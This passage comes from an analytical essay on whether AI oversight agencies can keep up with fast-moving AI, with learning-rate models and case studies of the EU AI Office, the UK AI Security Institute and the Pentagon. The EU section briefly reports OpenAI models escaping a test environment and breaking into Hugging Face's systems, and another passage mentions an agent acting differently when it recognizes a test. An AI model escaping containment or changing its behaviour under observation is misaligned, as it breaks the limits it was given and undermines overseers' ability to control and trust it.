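In this model, every institution moves toward this share, wherever it starts. If it knows less, the gap is wide and its knowledge grows faster than the frontier until it reaches that share. A slow learner ends up with a small share, but its knowledge then grows exponentially at the same rate as the frontier, so the share stays constant.

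Nelson and Phelps also concluded that the ability to learn is worth more when technology moves faster. With no erosion, raising *φ* from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the long-run share from 66.7 to 68.8 percent if *λ* is 0.25, and from 33.3 to 35.5 percent if *λ* is 1. In proportion to the starting share, the gain is about twice as large when the frontier moves faster.

### Learning that depends on what the body already knows

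The gap model has an odd consequence, which is that a body that knows nothing about AI learns faster than any other. This is hard to square with the evidence that people and organizations need prior related knowledge to learn. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare it with a logistic model, in which learning also depends on what the learner already knows. In their version a country can invent things as well as copy them. For an overseer that invents little and forgets some of what it learns, the model becomes:

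d*K*/d*t* = *cK*(1 − *K*/*F*) − *δK*

The term in brackets is the share of the frontier that the body does not yet know. A body learns slowly if it knows very little, because it has little to build on, and also if it knows nearly everything. It learns fastest when it knows half. The constant *c* is the rate at which its knowledge would grow if almost everything were still to learn and it forgot nothing. The share holds steady when:

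*K*/*F* = 1 − (*λ* + *δ*)/*c*

This works only if *c* is greater than *λ* + *δ*. Otherwise the share shrinks toward zero, because the body's knowledge cannot grow as fast as the frontier, even when everything is still left to learn.

The table shows what a body would learn in a year at its current pace if the frontier stood at 100 units, with *φ* and *c* both 0.5 and no erosion. The last two columns show how much it would have to learn to keep its share.

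| Body knows | Learns, gap model | Learns, logistic model | Needs if *λ* = 0.25 | Needs if *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 90 |

A body that knows 5 units learns about twenty times as much in the gap model as in the logistic model, where it learns 2.4 units. That is enough to gain on a slow frontier but not on a fast one. When the frontier is fast, the body has a smaller share to build on the next year, which is how lockout occurs in the model.

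The logistic model doesn't fully match Cohen and Levinthal's argument that an organization could lock itself out by starting late. In the model, a body that knows anything at all eventually reaches the same share of the frontier whenever it starts, provided *c* is high enough. If *c* is too low, its share falls even after a good start. Suppose *λ* is 1, *c* is 0.5, and an agency hires enough experts to know half the frontier. It would know 25 percent after one year and 8 percent after three, although its total knowledge would grow every year.

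A late start delays learning. With *λ* at 0.25 and no erosion, a body that begins with 1 percent of the frontier needs almost 16 years to reach 25 percent, and one that begins with 10 percent needs five and a half. In the gap model, going from 1 to 25 percent takes about seven months. Sixteen years is close enough to lockout for most purposes. A late start causes permanent lockout only if *c* itself depends on what the body knows, for instance because an ignorant agency sees no reason to spend money on learning.

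### The test on 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel compared the two models using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured each country's technology by its total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labor do not explain. They treated the United States as the frontier and used average years of schooling among people over 25 as a proxy for the ability to learn.

Their equation becomes the gap model when a number in it, *s*, is −1, and the logistic model when *s* is 1. In a draft with the same title, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) estimated *s* at 2.3 (standard error 1.4) in one version and 3.2 (standard error 1.9) in another. The estimates are imprecise, but they favor the logistic model because both are more than two standard errors above −1 and only about one above 1.

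Benhabib and Spiegel calculated from the version they preferred that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years. In their draft, they contrast this with the whole sample, reporting that 49 of the 84 countries grew faster than the United States. But only 32 did according to the draft's table of growth rates. By the same table, 29 of the 56 countries above the threshold, excluding the United States, also fell behind.

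81 percent of the countries below the threshold lost ground, compared with 52 percent of those above it. The difference is real but less striking than the draft suggests. Some countries above the threshold, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, started close to the American level, and in the model such countries can slip back to a lower long-run share. The threshold is also uncertain. Other versions of the equation that used schooling in 1960 put it at 1.29 or 2.75 years, and one gave no usable threshold. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same growth figures, so the 22 of 27 countries that lost ground below it are not an independent prediction, as they more or less acknowledge.

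By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold, even though it had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling too. Other countries had escaped by improving their ability to learn, though it took decades. *Cognitive Skills, Innovation and Technology Diffusion* (Messinis and Ahmed, 2012) reexamined the model with a new index of human capital and again found that skills help countries innovate and adopt technology.

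Countries are very different from an oversight body, which can replace much of its staff in a few years. The study estimated learning rates of only a few percent a year, even in well-schooled countries. It therefore gives some reason to take the threshold seriously, but doesn't show where the threshold lies for an agency.

### Long-run shares under different conditions

The next table shows the long-run results with *φ* and *c* still at 0.5 a year, values chosen for illustration. The last column gives the time lag in the gap model, which is how long ago the frontier was where the body is now.

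| Frontier growth (*λ*) | Erosion (*δ*) | Share known, gap model | Share known, logistic model | Time lag, gap model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 67% | 50% | 1.6 years |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 53% | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | falls toward zero | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 29% | falls toward zero | 1.2 years |

At an erosion rate of 0.2, a body that learned nothing new would lose 18 percent of its knowledge in a year. With the slower frontier, this erosion lowers the share of frontier knowledge a body holds by 14 percentage points in the gap model and 40 in the logistic model. In the logistic model, that share depends on how far *c* exceeds *λ* + *δ*, and erosion cuts this margin from 0.25 to 0.05.

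Small improvements matter a great deal when the margin is this thin. Halving erosion to 0.1 would triple the share, from 10 to 30 percent, and raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift it to 25 percent. But if an agency forgot as fast as Lockheed did in Benkard's study, *δ* would be about 0.49 and the agency would be well below the threshold. Far below the threshold, even a big improvement may not be enough. With *λ* at 1, for example, doubling *c* to 1 would only slow the share's decline toward zero.

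Overseers fall behind when AI helps developers more than it helps them. A faster frontier does less harm if the same technology also speeds up the overseer. For example, if AI doubled *φ*, *c* and *λ* from the values in the table's second row, and erosion stayed at 0.2, the share would rise from 53 to 59 percent in the gap model and from 10 to 30 percent in the logistic one.

### Why "months behind" can mislead

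People often describe a gap in months because months are easy to understand. But the table shows the time lag shrinking from 1.6 to 1.1 years when *λ* rises from 0.25 to 1 without erosion, while the share known in the gap model falls from 67 to 33 percent. The lag is the time the frontier took to grow from *K* to *F*:

lag = ln(*F*/*K*)/*λ*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A fast frontier covers a wide gap in little time, so the body looks more up to date although it knows a smaller part of what there is to know. Equally, a body that is exactly one year behind knows 78 percent of a frontier that grows at 0.25, but only 37 percent of one that grows at 1.

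In February 2026, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If what an overseer has to know grew at these speeds, *λ* would have risen from about 1.0 to 1.8. A body with *φ* at 0.5 and no erosion would eventually be 10 months behind instead of 13, but it would know only 22 percent of what it had to know instead of 32 percent. A task twice as long does not necessarily give an overseer twice as much to learn, so these figures only show the direction of the error.

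CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, also measured lag in months, and found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, was about 8 months behind the frontier. On its scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 solves it 42 percent of the time. Had the frontier moved half as fast, a model 8 months behind would have solved it 72 percent of the time. The same lag in months can mean different gaps in capability, depending on how fast the frontier moves. CAISI was comparing developers, but this problem also arises when an agency reports its own lag.

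Research papers give the closest thing to a measurement of how far behind outside evaluators are. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time. It measured the gap in points on an index of AI capability, because models released on the same day, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, can differ in ability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was widening by about 4 points a year.

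The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers did not give the date of their tests. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 analyzable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in a medical study rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Some increase was inevitable because discontinued models keep aging, but researchers' moves to newer models offset only 56 percent of the aging that would otherwise have occurred.

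The median randomized trial tested a model that was 21 months old, but slow research was not the main reason. In 62 percent of the trials, the model studied belonged to a family that its developer had discontinued. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other research, though only 22 trials were in that group. An agency with fast, capable staff could likewise fall behind if it keeps them working on old products.

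### Where the assumptions are weak

Nobody has measured *φ*, *c* or *δ* for an oversight body, so the models can show what follows from given rates but not whether any particular agency is keeping up. Herrera lists "governance latency" among the concepts for researchers to make measurable.

They also treat knowledge as a single quantity, when it can vary widely by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found similar unevenness in an AI model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a leading model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking, so it was about six months behind overall but four months behind at hacking. An agency's knowledge is probably even more uneven. If its staff know 90 percent of what they need about statistics and 10 percent of what they need about AI agents, the 50 percent average is a poor guide to whether they can judge an agent.

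Whether an agency keeps up can depend on how much of its knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next. Suppose new generations arrive twice a year, *λ* is 0.25, *c* is 0.5, and new generations are the only reason the agency loses knowledge. If each generation makes 5 percent of the agency's knowledge useless, its long-run share in the logistic model is about 30 percent. If each makes 20 percent useless, the share shrinks toward zero. Skills that mostly carry over, such as test design, put an agency closer to the first case.

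The fall to zero is probably too pessimistic, because the logistic model lets an agency learn only by building on what it already knows. A real agency can also take a course or ask another agency for help. If such help closed 5 percent of the gap each year, on top of the logistic learning, then with *λ* at 1, *c* at 0.5 and no erosion, the agency would settle at about 8 percent of the frontier. That is still very little, but the agency could build on it if its budget improved.

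An overseer may also need to follow only part of the frontier. A hospital that uses one version of a product for two years mainly has to understand that version, while a team that warns the government about new hacking abilities needs to know about the latest models. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "[d]istance from the frontier is not distance from truth," and a finding about an old model may still hold for a new one.

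How much a lower requirement helps depends on which model is right. With *λ* at 1 and *δ* at 0.2, lowering the requirement from 60 to 30 percent of the frontier reduces the required *φ* from 1.8 to 0.51 in the gap model. In the logistic model, the same change reduces the required *c* only from 3 to 1.7, and *c* must stay above 1.2 however little the body needs to know.

### What data would settle the rates

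To estimate *λ*, outside experts could write a list every six months of what an overseer of a particular kind of system ought to know, such as its common faults and the tests that expose them. The growth of the list would give *λ*. Removals of items that no longer applied would give the part of *δ* due to obsolescence. Benchmark trends are easier to collect, but they measure what models can do, which may grow faster or slower than what an overseer needs to know.

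An agency could estimate its learning rate by taking fifty important findings from the past two years and recording when each one first affected its work. In the gap model, the learning rate *φ* is one divided by the average delay in years, so if findings typically took 24 weeks, as in the earlier claims-agent example, *φ* would be about 2. The agency would also have to count the findings it never used, or the estimate would be too high.

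METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records when METR added its estimate for each model. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in the month of its release and GPT-5.2 about two months after release. In May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5, which CAISI had already tested. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that it cannot cover every model. These delays apply to one measurement and don't cover everything METR knows. METR also warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

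An agency could estimate the rest of *δ* by giving staff the same practical exercises twice, a year apart, with no training in between, and counting the skills of anyone who left as lost. It would have to exclude exercises that no longer applied to current systems, to avoid counting obsolescence twice.

A similar exercise could show which of the two models fits oversight better. Several agencies could take a test of 100 questions about current AI systems, study for six months, and take it again. With *φ* at 0.5, the gap model predicts that an agency that began with 10 right answers would gain about 20, and one that began with 50 would gain about 11. With *c* at 0.5, the logistic model predicts gains of about 2 and 6 for the same two agencies. The agencies would need to put similar effort into studying, and a clear answer might require a few dozen of them. If those that knew least consistently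 gained least, that would be good evidence that lockout is a danger for overseers too.

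## Whether capacity can be built before it is needed

An agency that starts hiring AI specialists after a serious incident has to recruit and train them while ministers wait for answers. The case for starting earlier has four premises:

1. Building the capacity to judge AI systems takes a long time.
2. Building it faster costs more or gives a worse result.
3. Nobody can say in advance when an agency will need it.
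4. An agency that isn't ready does harm, by letting a dangerous system through or by blocking a safe one.

If all four hold, an agency should start building capacity before it can point to a need. This argument is about knowledge and doesn't imply that governments should write rules early. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench weak measures, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Hiring a team of experts poses less of a dilemma than writing a rule, because an unnecessary team wastes money but doesn't bind any company.

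The third premise seems right. Xavier notes that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress, and that the OECD did not think the evidence could rule any of them out. A plateau looks much less likely after this year's results, which suggests that oversight capacity will be needed sooner, but the date is still unknown.

Overseers sometimes get a warning. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An agency that sees a worrying ability in a closed model therefore has perhaps half a year before people can use that ability without the developer's controls, which is barely enough time to hire someone.

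The fourth premise depends on how much harm a delay does. Suppose a standing unit costs $10 million a year, an unprepared agency would need 18 months to build one, and each month of delay costs the public $10 million. Having the unit ready would then save $180 million, so it is worth paying for if the chance of needing it in a given year is above about one in eighteen. These figures are invented, and the cost of a month's delay is the hardest to estimate. For example, the US government's order that took Fable 5 away from its users for 18 days may have prevented serious misuse or nothing at all.

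### Why haste costs more

The second premise comes from business strategy. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that firms cannot buy some of the things they need most, such as customers' trust or the ability to do good research, and have to build them up over time. They compare this to filling a bathtub. A manager can open the tap at once by spending more, but the water level takes time to rise, and some of the water is always leaking out.

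Dierickx and Cool call the penalty for hurrying a time compression diseconomy. They illustrate it with a joke in which an American asks a British lord how he grew such a beautiful lawn. The lord replies that it takes good soil, seed and regular watering, kept up for five centuries. They also suggest that business students may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles everything except the time. And they cite 1960s studies of industrial research as evidence that a firm gains more know-how by spending steadily over a given period than by spending at twice the rate for half as long.

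Dierickx and Cool explain that some firms stay ahead because rivals who start late cannot catch up quickly. An overseer has no rivals to hold off, so the diseconomy only makes it harder to recover from a late start. Dierickx and Cool also warn that many assets don't have this diseconomy. An agency can rent computers or install testing software within days and lose nothing by doing so quickly. Learning when to distrust a test result takes longer because staff need experience of many cases, including some in which they later found they were wrong.

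The economist Edith Penrose had identified one reason for the penalty in 1959, in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. A firm's experienced managers have to plan its expansion and work alongside the new managers until they function as a team, so the number of experienced managers limits how fast the firm can grow. Money does not remove this limit, because nobody outside the firm has worked in it. The same limit applies to technical recruits, who also have to learn a firm's unwritten procedures, as Cohen and Levinthal point out.

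For example, a testing unit might have 40 trained staff, and each newcomer might need half of one trained person's time for six months. For simplicity, this example assumes that newcomers contribute nothing during those months.

| Newcomers | Trained staff needed to teach them | Capacity left for six months | Trained staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 75% | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 80 |
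| 80 | 40 | None | 120 |

The unit cannot take on more than 80 people at once, whatever its budget, because it would have nobody left to train the rest. If it never used more than a quarter of its capacity for training, it could hire 20 people, then 30, then another 30, and have 120 trained staff after 18 months.

Hiring all 80 at once produces more work over those 18 months, 120 staff-years compared with 75. But the unit does no work in the first six months, when an agency responding to an incident most needs its testers. The figures also assume that training is equally good either way, which is doubtful because newcomers learn partly by watching colleagues handle real cases. If everyone starts together, there are no such colleagues to watch during those six months.

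The time a unit needs to reach a given size depends heavily on how many trained people it starts with. A unit that began with 4 and kept to the same limit would need about four and a half years to reach 120. So an agency that cannot justify a large AI unit today could still gain a lot from a small one, because those few people would later train the rest.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

A good objection to building early is that much of what an agency learns about AI will soon be useless. Posen and Levinthal (2011), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, examine a more general form of this problem. When the world changes, an organization's old knowledge loses value, and the usual advice is to learn something new. But if the world keeps changing, the new knowledge will lose value too, so the reward for acquiring it is smaller.

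*Chasing a Moving Target* uses a "multiarmed bandit" model to study how organizations should respond to change. The model treats an organization like a gambler who doesn't know which slot machine pays best and has to use some turns to find out. If the payouts keep changing, what the gambler learns today may be wrong tomorrow. The paper concludes that under some conditions an organization should respond to change by making better use of what it already knows.

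A testing unit can face the same choice. Suppose a new test takes six staff-weeks to develop and then saves one staff-week a month. If the test stays useful for a year, the unit gains six staff-weeks. If vendors' new products make it obsolete after four months, the unit loses two staff-weeks and would have done better to keep an imperfect old test.

This is a strong argument against studying every new model in detail. It is weaker when applied to an agency with no AI staff, which has no earlier knowledge to fall back on, and it applies much less to lasting skills, such as designing a test or reconstructing an incident.

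The table compares the total cost of reaching the same level of knowledge by a known date when the agency spreads its spending evenly over different periods. It assumes that learning twice as much in a year takes four times the spending, which is one simple way to represent a time compression diseconomy. The cost of reaching that level in one year without erosion is set at 100.

| Time spent building | No erosion | Erosion rate of 0.2 | Erosion rate of 1 |
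|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200 | 221 | 323 |
| 1 year | 100 | 122 | 250 |
| 2 years | 50 | 74 | 268 |
| 4 years | 25 | 53 | 415 |

At an erosion rate of 0.2 per year, an agency saves more than half the cost by building capacity over four years instead of one. At a rate of 1, it loses 63 percent of its knowledge in a year if it doesn't renew it. Most of what it learns early is then gone before it is needed, so the cheapest plan is to start about 15 months ahead. Under these assumptions, the best lead time in years is roughly 1.26 divided by the erosion rate.

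Erosion matters even more when nobody knows when the capacity will be needed, because the agency has to maintain it until then. On the same scale, upkeep costs 4 a year at the lower erosion rate and 100 a year at the higher one. An agency can afford to maintain lasting skills for a decade, but it could easily spend more on keeping up with particular models than it would ever save.

It would therefore make sense for agencies to build capacity in test design, statistics and incident analysis early, and to learn most of the details of individual products only when a decision is near. People learn to design tests by testing something, so some product knowledge has to come early too, but a team can practice on a few current models and ignore the rest. If oversight has a catch-up threshold, building early does not protect an agency that is below it.

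### Idle teams and wrong guesses

An oversight team set up before it is needed may not last until it is. Its skills fade without practice, and a finance ministry looking for savings may cut a unit that hasn't had to make a decision in three years. Even a busy unit with a legal mandate can face cuts, as the Pentagon's weapons testing office did.

The best protection is probably to give the team ordinary work. It could test AI products that the government already uses, or review other agencies' contracts before they sign them. That would keep its skills in use and produce results that a budget committee can see. In an emergency the team could drop this work for a few months without much harm, so the agency would have spare capacity without idle staff. But other departments may come to depend on the routine work and complain when it stops.

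An agency may also build the wrong skills. Dierickx and Cool give the example of Xerox, which had an extensive network to service its copiers. Part of that network lost its value when Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing. The chatbot testers in the earlier example had a similar problem when their vendor turned its chatbot into an agent.

Xavier proposes reviewing arrangements every three or six months and deciding in advance what will trigger a stronger response. For instance, an agency might plan to double its cybersecurity team once downloadable models can complete a certain simulated attack. This limits how much the agency spends before it knows the extra staff are needed. But a trigger works only if the agency already has a few people who can run the simulation and interpret the result. Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework.

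Hiring people with varied backgrounds also makes a wrong guess less damaging. But they are more expensive to find than people who match a narrow job description, and a civil service that scores applicants against a fixed list of requirements may reject them.

### Rules that need less knowledge

Governments could also choose rules that don't require officials to understand the technology so well. Under liability, a company pays for the harm its AI system causes, so it has a reason to act on the faults it knows about, and no official has to approve the design. An outcome standard sets a required result, such as a maximum error rate, and lets the company decide how to meet it.

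In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than regulation. Liability has an advantage when companies know more about a risk than officials do, as is the case with AI. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the company would probably never face a lawsuit.

Liability still requires somebody to notice the harm and show what caused it. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay may not know that an AI agent made the decision. If the patient sues, and liability depends on whether the developer was careless, the court has to work out what a careful developer would have done. It will rely on expert witnesses, who come from the same small group that regulators are trying to hire from. So liability moves some of the work of understanding AI from agencies to courts, and delays it until after the harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter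 #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Parliament member Axel Voss argues the European Union has neglected AI liability, and that other members have proposed adding it to the AI Act.

An outcome standard requires someone to choose the right measure and check it. Suppose the law allows an insurer's AI agent to get no more than 1 decision in 1,000 wrong. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, inspectors would have to redo 2,995 randomly chosen decisions to be 95 percent confident that it meets the standard. At half an hour each, that would take one person most of a working year.

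The inspectors would mainly need to understand insurance claims, which an insurance regulator's staff already do. If they sample decisions the agent made for real customers, they also don't have to worry that it behaved differently because it recognized a test. This is an attractive way to begin for an agency that knows little about AI.

Liability and outcome standards are inadequate for harm that a society cannot accept even once. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, there is no record of outcomes to inspect beforehand, and no company could pay for the consequences. Someone has to judge the model before the harm occurs. The case for building knowledge early is therefore strongest for the most dangerous abilities and weaker for everyday consumer products, where these tools can give an agency more time.

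### A year's notice for the EU AI Office

The European Union gave its AI Office time to prepare before enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In the meantime it advised companies, received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It can now demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

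That is close to what advocates of building capacity early recommend. The Office knew when it would need its staff and could learn from companies before it had to judge them. But hiring was slow. In autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had no head of its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024.

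Some months before the powers began, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office had evidently grown but had probably not reached its target of 160.

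Later staff counts seem to conflict because they cover different groups. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people, all in the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people across two units, one that handles the risks of the most advanced models and one that handles regulation and compliance. If 36 of the 71 work on advanced models, about 35 work on compliance. The difference between 36 and Virkkunen's "over 40" could reflect departures or different counting methods. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk.

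McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people as enforcement started. Politis reported about 40 additional positions, which the Commission expected to become available during 2027. These are most likely the same posts. If so, the extra staff will start work five to seventeen months after the enforcement powers took effect.

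With 40 more people, the two units would have about 111. Voss argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Office's work has meanwhile grown, because a change to the law made it responsible for supervising AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

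Hiring, rather than training, seems to hold the Office back. By the rule in the earlier example, training 40 newcomers at once would take up 28 percent of the capacity of 71 staff for six months, and less if the newcomers came in two groups. But Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies often pay more than a million. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces pressure to balance nationalities. Some candidates took other jobs because the hiring process lasted months.

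A larger budget would let the Office raise pay but would not change the citizenship rule or shorten the hiring procedure. The procedure may be the easiest of the three to fix, and fixing it would matter most in an emergency, when the Office would have to hire quickly.

The Office has used its powers promptly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The year of dialogues probably helped, because its staff would already have known what the companies had and what to ask for. Nobody outside the Office can yet tell whether 36 or 40 people can properly assess the replies. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, though the panel first met only around the time the powers began.

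An agency may need its powers before they take effect. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the Office's powers had not yet begun. Even if they had, it would have been unclear whether the breach was covered, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report.

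### Growth without powers at the UK institute

Britain built its AI Security Institute without first giving it any rules to enforce. The institute is a research directorate inside a government department, and developers give it access voluntarily. It started in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the EU office's initial €46.5 million. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It is fairest to compare those 90 with the 40 or so people in the EU's safety unit, since many of the EU office's other staff apply the law or promote AI.

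The institute's yearly budget is about eight times that of the American testing center, which would make it roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for its testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Money was only part of the reason the institute grew. It could pay more than usual civil service salaries, and it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Several of its senior people came from leading AI developers, so they already knew what a large model is and how companies train one.

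At the pace in the earlier example, where a unit never gives up more than a quarter of its capacity, a team of 4 would have reached only about 20 in two years, and the institute grew far faster. Recruits who are already experts need less training, and a new body has no existing casework to neglect while staff teach one another. The second advantage disappears once an agency has companies to supervise and legal deadlines to meet, which is a good reason to build the team before passing the law.

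Building in this order has drawbacks. The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and it has no practice making decisions that a company might challenge in court. If Parliament gave it enforcement powers next year, it would have to learn to use them quickly, much as the EU office is trying to find technical staff quickly. A minister can also shrink a directorate more easily than repeal a statute, and the recent history of the American testing center shows how soon priorities can change.

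One oversight body can also weaken another by hiring its staff. At least two people left the EU AI Office for the British institute in 2025. They may do more good there, and British test results are useful to European officials too. But if every government builds early and recruits from the same few hundred people, salaries will rise faster than total oversight capacity. Governments would add more capacity if they spent some of the money on training new specialists.

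### Seven empty posts at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department planned for AI oversight staff early but left most of the positions vacant. In 2023, a memo authorized ten positions for its Responsible AI program, which is meant to ensure that military AI is safe and trustworthy. By February 2026, the department had filled three of them, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

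Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they were unlikely to fill the remaining posts while their office reorganized. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the office had lost its direct line to the deputy secretary of defense in August 2025, when the department placed it under the research and engineering branch. The department had approved the posts, but filling them was not a high enough priority to continue during the reorganization, so a shortage of AI experts may not have been the main problem.

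In April 2026, 29 of the program's 64 planned pieces of work were incomplete. The council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during those months that other parts could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others were doing things while it set up its own oversight.

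GAO did not show that the vacancies led to a bad decision about any AI system. The department also spreads much of this work across the military services and agencies. Nine of the ten that GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies or taken steps toward doing so. But they were all looking to a central office for guidance, and the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

The department has agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing problem. It also agreed to write a charter for the council that sets out members' roles and how often they meet. Writing the charter will take a few weeks. Hiring will take longer, even if the money and posts are available. If each newcomer needs half of a trained colleague's time for six months, the three people now in the program could not train seven newcomers at once, even if they stopped all their other work. They could train four in the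 first six months, using two-thirds of their time, and the other three in the next six.
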